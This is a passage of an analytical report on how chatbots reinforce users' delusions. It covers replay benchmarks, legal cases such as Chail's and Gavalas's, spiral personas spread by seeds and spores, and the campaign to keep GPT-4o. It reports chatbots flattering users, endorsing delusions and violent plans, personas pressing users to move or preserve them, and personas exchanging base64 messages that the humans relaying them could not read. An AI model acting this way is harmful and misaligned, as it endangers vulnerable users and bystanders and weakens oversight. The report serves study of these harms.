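Researchers can test how a chatbot responds without putting anyone at risk. Early tests such as *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which had 16 cases of 12 turns each, used invented conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used 589 excerpts from real conversations, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 people who had experienced delusions. The researchers gave a newer model each excerpt up to a given user message, had it write the next reply, and used another model to judge that reply.

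The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, in 86.2% of their replies. Every model tested did better, but almost any new reply would have looked like an improvement, because the researchers had picked these stretches for their harmful replies. A fairer baseline is the 50.3% that GPT-4o scored when they ran it again. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much better than that, at 15.6%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.1%) and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 (about 70%) did worse. Larger and newer models were not consistently better, and giving GPT-5.4 more reasoning before it replied made no clear difference.

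Longer histories made some behaviour worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, failures to discourage self-harm in response to suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Most safety tests use short conversations, so they are likely to miss this effect. The replay method cannot show whether a better reply would have changed the person's mind, because the user's next message is already fixed. It tests whether a model can recover once a conversation has gone wrong, but not whether the model would have let it get that far.

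In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how delusional spirals develop from the start, using another language model to play the user. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, and human graders marked every reply. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. GPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely pushed back.

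The same study casts doubt on testing chatbots through a programming interface, as most researchers do, rather than in the product people use. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the interface as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the interface. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated a test through one of these interfaces two months later, the model's behaviour had reversed, although its name had not changed. A company can therefore reduce a chatbot's tendency to reinforce delusions, but it can also undo the improvement without telling users or outside researchers.

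## Users who did harm at a chatbot's urging

People sometimes act on a false belief that a chatbot has supported, and in a few well-documented cases they did something grave. The evidence is strongest in the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who pleaded guilty in an English court after a plot to kill the Queen. In the cases of Stein-Erik Soelberg, Allan Brooks and Jonathan Gavalas, much of the public record comes from lawsuits, in which the plaintiffs choose what to quote.

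### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and told an officer he was there to kill the Queen. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out the sequence of events in detail because the judge had to decide how far Chail was responsible.

Chail had formed his plan before he used the chatbot. He said he conceived it early in 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He applied for military posts to get closer to the royal family, and he bought the weapon on 9 November. He did not join Replika, an app on which users create an artificial companion, until 2 December, 23 days before his arrest. He named his companion Sarai.

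Sarai's replies supported the plan. When Chail wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot answered "that's very wise", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, and told him he could do it. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him. He booked his train to Windsor the same day, so the chatbot may have influenced the timing, if it influenced anything.

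Sarai had also told Chail that his purpose was to live. He later told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, decided he was not a killer, and walked up to the officer. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail gave up. The chatbot had encouraged the plan and also supplied the reason for abandoning it. An agreeable program could easily do both, because Chail sometimes wrote about killing and sometimes asked for comfort.

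Three psychiatrists gave evidence, and they disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic. Dr Brown and Dr Hafferty, who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, believed he was. Brown added that Chail's loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts would have made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, found no psychosis. He pointed out that Chail knew he was talking to a program and had asked whether it loved him only because of its programming. But he also thought the chatbot's supportive replies may have strengthened Chail's intentions.

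Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by December and had become so no earlier than September. But Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill, so he still bore significant responsibility. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in hospital.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Police say Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. He had posted several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that in these videos the chatbot assures him he is sane, supports his suspicion of a conspiracy, and tells him he has a divine mission. ChatGPT also affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had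 tried to poison him.

Adams's estate alleges that, over months of conversations, ChatGPT taught Soelberg to trust nobody else and turned him against her. The published chats contain no specific discussion of Soelberg killing Adams or himself, and the estate says OpenAI has declined to hand over the full history. The videos are good evidence that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, but they do not show that it suggested violence.

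Soelberg was also unwell before he used ChatGPT. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing his own estate, dates the decline in his mental health to around 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released the chatbot. Nobody stopped his conversations with it in time. Adams had never used ChatGPT and, according to her estate, did not know about its messages to her son, so she could not contradict them.

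### Allan Brooks

Brooks, a Canadian in his late forties, harmed no one. According to his *Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI, he began using ChatGPT in 2023 for emails and work tasks, and for nearly two years it was simply a useful tool. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times reconstructed what happened next from his transcript in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025).

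In May 2025 Brooks asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi. Over the next three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, the chatbot persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked it more than 50 times whether this was real, and each time it reassured him. At its urging he warned government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, and hardly anyone replied.

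Brooks finally described the discovery to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real. Gemini had not taken part in the earlier conversation, so it had no pattern of agreement to continue. Asking ChatGPT again could not have given him an independent check. Brooks had no history of mental illness, which makes his case harder than Soelberg's to attribute to an existing disorder.

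### Jonathan Gavalas

Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His family brought the first wrongful-death suit against Google over its chatbot. According to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, he began using Gemini in August for writing, shopping and travel plans. The family alleges that within days the exchanges resembled a romance, and that Gemini later presented itself as his sentient "AI wife".

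The complaint, as described in The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*, alleges that Gemini told Gavalas he had been chosen to free it from captivity and gave him "missions". For one of these, it allegedly sent him to a storage facility near Miami's airport to intercept a truck supposedly carrying a humanoid robot and stage an accident that left no witnesses. Gavalas allegedly drove more than 90 minutes to the facility, armed, and would have carried out the attack if a truck had appeared. When he asked whether this was a role-playing game, Gemini allegedly dismissed the doubt. The family alleges that the chatbot later described his death as the way for them to be together.

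Google answered that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Both accounts could be true, because a weeks-long conversation can contain both hotline referrals and encouragement. Only the full transcript could show how often each occurred and whether Gavalas had introduced parts of the story himself.

If the complaint is accurate, this case differs from Chail's because the violent aim did not begin with the user. Chail already had a target when he went to the chatbot, whereas Gemini gave Gavalas a place, a target and a reason. But the mission depended on a truck that Gemini had invented, so when Gavalas went to carry it out, there was nobody to attack.

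### The lawsuits in December 2026

Most of the private suits against OpenAI over psychological harm are in San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court there coordinated twelve of them in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the suits brought by Brooks, by the bank acting for Adams's estate, and by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Soelberg's estate has sued separately, and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop that case.

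Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida's suit in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They accuse the company of claiming that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted with violence and suicide. They also cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent.

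Other suits concern mass shootings. Families and survivors of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI, and the Florida Attorney General reports that state prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading the gunman's ChatGPT logs. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in November 2026 to dismiss the amended civil claims.

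OpenAI faces similar claims over a school shooting in Canada in February 2026. Surviving teachers, staff and students filed 30 more suits in September, alleging that ChatGPT assisted and encouraged the attacker (Field, 2026, *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting*). OpenAI replied in November that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

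OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. It attributes any harm at least partly to his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The same article describes a suit by James Gates, who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence, so the alleged plot is unproven.

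On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families in San Francisco were still finding out whether they could hold the company legally responsible. A verdict for them would not necessarily settle the scientific question. Under California law, a product's defect must be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be the only one, so a jury could find OpenAI liable even if a user's illness also contributed.

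### How many users are affected

Lawsuits cannot show how common such harm is. OpenAI published the broadest figures in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The approximate numbers in the last column are based on the company's weekly users at the time, about 800 million.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
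| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimates might change. The estimates also include everyone who showed these signs, whatever the cause, even people who were ill before they used ChatGPT. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is more than four times the share of users who, by OpenAI's estimate, showed signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT could therefore have this many users with signs of psychosis even if it never made anyone worse.

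The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients, about one in 1,400, whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, most often by worsening delusions. The true number could be much higher, because clinicians recorded chatbot use only if it came up and they thought it worth noting. It could also be lower, because ChatGPT may not have worsened the delusions that clinicians recorded as involving it.

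The Human Line Project, the support organisation that helped recruit people for the chat-log study, had collected almost 300 cases by late 2025. People contact the project because they believe a chatbot harmed them or a relative. The count shows that the problem extends well beyond the few cases in the news, but we cannot estimate a rate from it because nobody knows how many similar users never got in touch.

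### Whether the chatbot made the difference

Showing that a chatbot caused an act requires knowing what the person would have done without it. Chail already had a plan and a weapon, and Soelberg had been unwell for years. In both cases the chatbot could have made the outcome more likely, or made it happen sooner, without being the main cause.

Base rates are another reason for caution. The world's homicide rate is roughly six per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users killed at a tenth of that rate, they would still kill nearly 5,000 people a year, and many of those killers would have talked to the chatbot about their lives. A killer's use of ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed to the killing. Replies that endorse the specific delusion behind the act, as in Soelberg's videos, are much stronger evidence.

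Journalists and lawyers also look for conversations that ended badly. Someone whom a chatbot talked out of violence has no reason to sue and may never tell anyone. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of such unreported benefits. Of the 1,006 students surveyed, all users of Replika, the app Chail had used, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These accounts are self-reported and the survey had no comparison group, but the same is true of many accounts of harm. The Danish records also include patients who used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or relieve loneliness.

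Psychiatrists disagree about how much chatbots contribute to the harm. Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis, and he considers their tendency to validate what users say a plausible cause of harm. Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist who reported seeing a dozen such patients in 2025, is more cautious and describes AI as one factor alongside others such as job loss, drug use and lack of sleep.

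A chatbot's role in a user's psychosis is hard to establish, as a case published in 2025 by the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and his colleagues shows. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis. Her doctors could not separate these causes, and a court that sees only selected messages would find it even harder to do so.

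Chatbots probably contribute to some of these acts, especially when they endorse a delusion for weeks and the user has few other people to talk to. There is much weaker evidence that they often drive people to violence who were previously well and had no violent intentions. Brooks comes closest to having been well beforehand, but he wrote warnings to officials and hurt nobody. Gavalas may be such a case, if the full transcript supports his family's account.

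### Grave acts without a common end

Hilliard's findings and Soelberg's videos show that a chatbot that only answers messages can reinforce a person's readiness to do something irreversible, or at least fail to weaken it. The harm can also reach people who never used the product, such as Adams. Some of the users lost control of their own lives, in the broad sense of *Reframing AI Loss of Control*.

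But the four men did not know of one another and had no common purpose. Chail wanted revenge for a massacre, Soelberg feared his mother, Brooks tried to protect the internet, and Gavalas allegedly set out to rescue an imaginary wife. The idea that a chatbot is alive recurred in three of the cases, but it led the men to do different things. Soelberg's chatbot told him he had "awakened" it, Gavalas's allegedly claimed to be conscious, and Chail thought an angel might be speaking through his.

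Violence also tends to end the collaboration. Soelberg and Gavalas died, and Chail went to a secure hospital, so none of them could carry out a next step. Brooks was much better suited to a long project. He gave his chatbot about 100 hours a week for three weeks, wrote to officials under his own name, and was willing to come back every day. A user like him, whose actions seem reasonable enough that nobody calls the police, could keep a project going much longer than one who turns to violence.

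## People who carry an AI's memory from one session to the next

A project much longer than Allan Brooks's three weeks would need a record that survives between conversations. In 2025 some users began saving what a chatbot wrote and giving it back to the chatbot later, to preserve a particular chatbot character.

### How saved text gives a stateless model a memory

A language model's reply depends on its weights, the numbers that training fixed, and on the text in its context window. Nothing a user types changes the weights. But suppose a woman ends each conversation by asking for a summary, saves it, and pastes it at the top of the next one. Each session then has two steps:

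reply = Model(notes, new message)

next notes = what she keeps from the old notes and the reply

Although the model stays the same, an answer saved in the notes in March can shape one in June. An error in the notes can also persist, because the model has no other record of what happened. The woman decides what to keep, and she may be more likely to save a sentence that moved her than one that cast doubt on the project. Her notes could then become more one-sided than the replies they came from.

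Text can return to a model in several ways, and some of them no longer need a person to do the copying.

| Store | How the text returns to a model | Whom it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Saved transcript or summary | The user pastes it into a new conversation | That user |
| Custom instructions | The product adds the user's standing text to each conversation | That user |
| Shared prompt | Other people copy it from a website | Anyone who tries it |
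| Public posts | A developer collects them to train a later model | Potentially every user of that model |
| Built-in memory | The product saves details and retrieves them automatically | That user |
| An agent's files | The agent writes notes and reads them when it next starts | People who rely on its work |

Built-in memory and agents' files are more convenient than copying and pasting, and they keep working when the user forgets about them. But a developer can usually limit or delete the memory in its own product. It can't do that to a text file on someone's computer, which the owner can paste into a competitor's chatbot. People who carry text between sessions therefore matter most when the text has to move to another company's product or outlast the original one.

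### Spiral personas, seeds and spores

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes people who carried text in this way. Lopez wanted to know what chatbots were doing with the users whom the press described as having AI-induced psychosis. She looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, without using AI in case it sabotaged the search.

Lopez kept finding a type of persona, a recognisable character that a model plays, which talked about spirals, recursion and its own awareness. She calls these *spiral personas*. Most of the cases did not involve psychosis. She found almost no spiral personas before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, nearly always among users of GPT-4o.

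Lopez arranges what she saw into monthly stages, though she notes that the timing and order vary. In April, a user reports having "awakened" a chatbot. In May, the user introduces the persona on Reddit, often with a manifesto the chatbot wrote, and stops posting about earlier interests. By June, the user and persona, together called a "dyad" by users, have a project. By July, some accounts post almost nothing but AI-written text, and users pass messages between chatbots so two personas can converse. In August, after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many people began returning to their old interests. Others had stopped earlier, most often because the chatbot told them too blatant a lie.

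Users spread this type of persona with a *seed*, a short prompt that calls it up in someone else's chatbot. They preserve one particular persona with a *spore*, a fuller set of information that defines it, so that they can restore it in a new conversation. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the right type. Users also shared guides detailed enough for people without technical skills to make spores. Other pairs of user and persona founded online communities, campaigned for AI rights, or wrote long treatises, many with the stated aim of getting their ideas into the training data of later models.

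Users often moved a persona from ChatGPT to another company's model, frequently at the chatbot's suggestion. Lopez reports that most large models could keep such a persona going, although the great majority of cases began with GPT-4o. One of the few exceptions was a man who seemed to have used only DeepSeek. A chatbot in an ordinary chat window needs a user to move the persona, because it cannot copy itself into a competitor's product. The user can do so within seconds by pasting in a description of the persona.

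Some users may also have relayed text they did not understand. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. Lopez presumes that the people relaying the messages no longer knew what was in them. She decoded them and found commitments to non-violence and the preservation of life. The content was harmless, but anyone who relayed it without reading it was no longer judging what the chatbot wrote.

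Lopez's evidence comes from public posts. She did not sample accounts at random or compare them with those of other chatbot users, and she found few transcripts of the private conversations. People who publish manifestos probably differ from those who don't. The monthly stages may partly reflect what was fashionable on Reddit rather than how an individual case develops.

It is also hard to tell whether the same themes recur because models tend to produce them or because users read one another's posts. Lopez thinks most cases arose independently, because some users were upset to find that strangers had posted insights they had thought were theirs alone. Similar themes appeared in the chat logs of the 19 harmed users, but those users were not a representative sample either.

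Built-in memory may not have been the original cause, because ChatGPT began drawing on past chats on 10 April 2025, after the rise had started. The sycophantic GPT-4o update came even later, and Lopez instead suspects an update on 27 March. Users did say the memory feature contributed, so it may have sustained personas that had begun for other reasons.

### Whether the text behaves like a parasite

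Lopez compares a persona to a parasite when it harms its user, usually by reinforcing false beliefs. Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* works out what would follow from this comparison. Douglas argues that a pattern of text is what replicates, passing between people and models, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona that expresses sincere goodwill can therefore belong to a pattern that spreads by harming people. A persona that appears to suffer might spread especially well, because readers want to help it.

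In biology, a parasite that needs its host to stay active for a long time in order to spread tends to do less harm than one that doesn't. Douglas applies this idea to four ways the text could spread.

| Route | What the pattern needs from a person | Harm that selection would tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | Months of regular conversation | Low |
| Posts that recruit other users | Enough good health to keep posting | Higher |
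| Training data for later models | A single upload | Highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing, once people no longer relay them | No limit that protects people |

He predicts that distinct variants of the text will develop for different routes of spread, so that seeds lead to more seeds and spores to more spores. He expects features that help the text spread, such as pleas for continuity and appeals for AI rights, to persist, while decorative ones such as spirals and alchemical symbols change. If developers filter out the known symbols, he expects versions without them to appear within months. He also expects many quiet, mild cases of harm and some severe ones.

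Whether the text spreads at all depends on its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new carriers that each carrier produces. A carrier here is someone who keeps the text in circulation. If there are *N* carriers at the start and each generation replaces the last, then after *g* generations there are

N × Rᵍ.

After five generations, 1,000 carriers become about 330 if *R* is 0.8 and about 2,490 if it is 1.2. A small change in behaviour can make this difference. Suppose each carrier's posts reach 400 people, 1% of them try the seed, and it works for half of those, giving two new personas per carrier. If 40% of the people it works for go on to spread the text, *R* is 0.8, and if 60% do, it is 1.2. These numbers are invented, except for the seed's success rate, which is roughly what Lopez saw in her few trials.

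A large wave can occur even when *R* is below 1, because a model can also start cases without any seed. If it starts 1,000 in each generation and *R* is 0.8, the number of carriers settles at 1,000 / (1 − 0.8), or 5,000. If the model then disappears, the number falls by a fifth in each generation. This fits Lopez's account, in which GPT-4o produced spiral personas unprompted and the phenomenon subsided when OpenAI withdrew the model. The wave of 2025 could have come mostly from one model's tendency to produce these personas, with only modest spread from person to person.

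The main objection to the parasite comparison came from a commenter on Douglas's essay, who argued that vaguely spiritual text is common in training data and delights some users, so training for engagement would favour it directly, without any competition between strains. Douglas acknowledges that the comparison could fail in several ways. People can remix text freely, AI systems may be able to plan in ways that parasites cannot, and developers can change the models in which the text has to survive.

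He also proposed a test: if the phenomenon looked as uniform in late 2026 as it had in 2025, that would count against strong selection. The informal evidence suggests decline more than differentiation. About half of the cases Lopez originally tracked were still active in December 2025, and a moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk later estimated that such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Neither figure measures how fast the text spreads, and private use could have grown while public posting shrank.

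### Misguided help

A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* offered the simpler explanation that these users believe they are helping sentient beings in trouble. Someone who believed this would naturally post strange manifestos and save a persona's description, just as Christians hand out Bibles because they believe what the Bible says. On this reading, people's beliefs about the text are the main cause of their behaviour, and an account that treats the text as an infection leaves those beliefs out.

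Lopez replied that a pattern can harm the people who carry it even if they act willingly and for good reasons. She also thought altruism was only part of the motive, because chatbots had given many users an inflated sense of their own importance. She had tried to write that most cases were harmless but could not honestly do so. However, she gave few details of users' beliefs, partly to protect their privacy.

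The two explanations are compatible, since a wish to help could be what makes the text spread. Copying the text preserves the persona whether the user is deluded or kind, but the commenter's point still matters for predicting which texts will spread, because a reproduction number does not explain why people copy them. It also matters for prevention. If users act on a belief that the persona is sentient, changing that belief should stop them, whereas filtering out spirals would only remove decoration.

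### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some users also tried to preserve the model itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese report, calls this the campaign's only victory.

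Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during those first days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. Few users talked about moving their companion elsewhere. One wrote of a persona named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For this user the persona existed only in GPT-4o, whereas users who make spores assume that a description can carry a persona into another model. Someone who believes the persona can't be moved has a reason to defend the model as well as save the transcript.

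In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, even when they had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI described this as a safety measure, and campaigners petitioned against it. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that newer models offered more warmth and customisation, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners replied that free users could not choose GPT-4o and that ChatGPT kept moving paying users to GPT-5.

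The campaign then grew. Its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called GPT-4o's retirement the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". Users in China, who use private networks to get around the government's block on ChatGPT, wrote to investors including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. Others tried to build substitutes, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI retired the model on schedule, and two weeks later more than thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside its San Francisco headquarters.

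Campaigners later shifted from demanding access to demanding preservation. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. In October a campaigner proposed a general policy of archiving retired models by releasing their weights. By then the main petition, started before the first removal, had 23,930 signatures, and ITHome reported that OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners' demands. Some versions of GPT-4o remained available to software developers, but TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the rest.

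*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives the broadest picture of what campaigners wanted. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and checks on its accuracy are incomplete. The table covers the 27,560 posts that made a demand, and a post could make several.

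| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain and answer for its decisions | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop changing how the model behaves, including by safety measures | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Preserve the model or let people run it themselves | 4% |

### Whether GPT-4o caused the campaign

Ordinary loyalty to a product explains much of this. People complain when a company removes something they have paid for and built their work around. In Lai's sample, about half of the posts that described the change as forced also demanded rights (16 of 31), compared with about 15% of the rest. Users also defend features they don't think of as friends. When OpenAI announced the end of ChatGPT's older voice mode in November 2026, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asked the company to keep it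 for practical, professional and accessibility reasons.

But relationships featured heavily in the GPT-4o campaign. Of the posts in which Wu found a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, more than any other reason. Training signals that reward pleasing answers may have helped make GPT-4o a model that people would defend. If so, the model contributed to the campaign even if none of its replies mentioned retirement.

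A stronger claim is that GPT-4o encouraged people to protest. Lopez says it "inspired" the campaign and doubts that its success was just luck. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, relays a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can influence people to oppose its retirement. However, Lai and Wu studied public posts, which cannot show what the chatbot told people in private. Better evidence would be transcripts in which GPT-4o raised its retirement or proposed a protest before the user did. A petition it drafted on request would show only that someone used it as a writing tool.

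Without such transcripts, people's attachment to a product they valued, and that many experienced as a companion, is enough to explain the campaign. Such a campaign can make a model harder to correct even if the model has no goal of surviving. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that attachment makes later safety updates politically or commercially difficult, and the campaigners opposed one of OpenAI's safety measures.

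So far the campaign has had only a modest effect on OpenAI. It helped keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another 190 days, after which the company withdrew it despite the protests. If OpenAI published the model's weights, it could not recall the copies that people downloaded. By October 2026, only 472 people had signed a separate petition for the weights to be published. Anyone with a spore can already load it into an open model that no company can withdraw, though the user who wrote about Rui would presumably not accept the result as him.

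## Plans that people carry out step by step

A saved record lets a chatbot resume a project, but someone still has to do the work between conversations. Often a person asks the chatbot how to start, does what it suggests, reports the result, asks "what next?" and repeats the cycle. A man who wants to open a café might begin by asking for a budget, then return a week later with the bank's reply. After 40 exchanges he has a loan, a lease and a menu, although the chatbot never wrote more than a page at a time and, like an oracle AI, affected the world only through him.

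### How checking makes short tasks add up

The person's contribution is easiest to see in a simplified model, in which the system is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work. If its 50% time horizon is one hour, its chance of completing *t* hours without an error is

2^(−t).

If a system has an independent 50% chance of getting each hour of work right, its chance of getting a whole 40-hour project right is 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. But if a person checks each hour's work and has the system redo any hour that failed, each hour takes two attempts on average, so the project takes about 80 attempts. The system is no more reliable than before, but the person catches each error before later work builds on it.

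People also miss errors. If the system gets an hour's work right with probability *s*, and the person misses a share *m* of the failures, then the work that the person accepts is correct with probability

s / (s + m(1 − s)).

If *s* is one half and the person misses one failure in ten, this comes to 10/11, or about 91%. The chance that all 40 hours are correct is (10/11)^40, or about 2%. The table extends the calculation to longer horizons and a more careful person.

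| System's 50% horizon | Alone | Person misses 1 failure in 10 | Person misses 1 failure in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | One in a trillion | 2% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 0.1% | 47% | 93% |
| 16 hours | 18% | 84% | 98% |

A careful person with the one-hour system is more likely to succeed than a careless person with the four-hour system.

Real failures are less regular than this, and a success rate of one in a trillion is far too low. On METR's fitted curve, with *b* = 1, a system with a one-hour horizon would complete about one 40-hour task in 41. Repeating a failed step is also less useful than the model implies, since a system may fail at the same step every time, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks. Someone who reaches such a step has to do it without the system or find a way around it. Some mistakes, such as a bad clause in a lease, are discovered only long after the check.

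A person using a weak AI system probably has to check its work carefully to finish a long project, and this checking gives them many chances to notice where the plan leads and object. This offers some protection against loss of control, but the protection shrinks as systems improve, because people can then finish long projects with less checking.

### The loop in ordinary use

There is some evidence that people extend what a model can do by working with it step by step. Anthropic (2026) studied a million chats and a million API requests from November 2025, mostly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose 50% horizon METR had put at about two hours. The API requests, each a single exchange, succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chats, where users could split up a task and correct mistakes, the success rate fell to half only on tasks that would take a person about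 19 hours.

The gap between 3.5 and 19 hours is suggestive, but neither figure is a clean measurement. Anthropic extrapolated the 19 hours from a straight line, and Claude itself estimated how long the tasks would take a person and judged whether each had succeeded. Users also choose tasks they expect Claude to do successfully. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that more experienced users were more likely to get successful responses. This may be because they are more skilled, or because people who get poor results stop using the product.

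The loop also depends on people doing what the chatbot suggests. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed such a problem reported following its advice. More than 60% reported following it even when the advice was consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse.

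Self-reports probably overstate how many people follow advice, since 59.5% of a control group that had talked about hobbies also reported following it. Nearly all the advice was safe, and the researchers blocked the few replies that might have done harm. Following the advice may have been reasonable, so the trial does not show that people would follow a bad plan.

People may check a chatbot's advice less as they get used to it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice every day for five days. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them. If repeated use raises trust, people will scrutinize the later steps of a plan less than the first ones, even though the later steps may matter more.

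### When users hand over the decisions

Some users almost entirely stop checking the AI's outputs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such users in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They measured disempowerment potential, which they divided into distortion of a user's beliefs about reality, of their value judgments and of their actions.

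Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to analyse the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those where the problem was very unlikely to arise, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. In conversations rated moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had taken effect, such as regret or action on a false belief. The researchers call this *actualised* disempowerment. Finally, the models grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

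The table combines the paper's rates of actualised disempowerment with the other rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Actualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, as when Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
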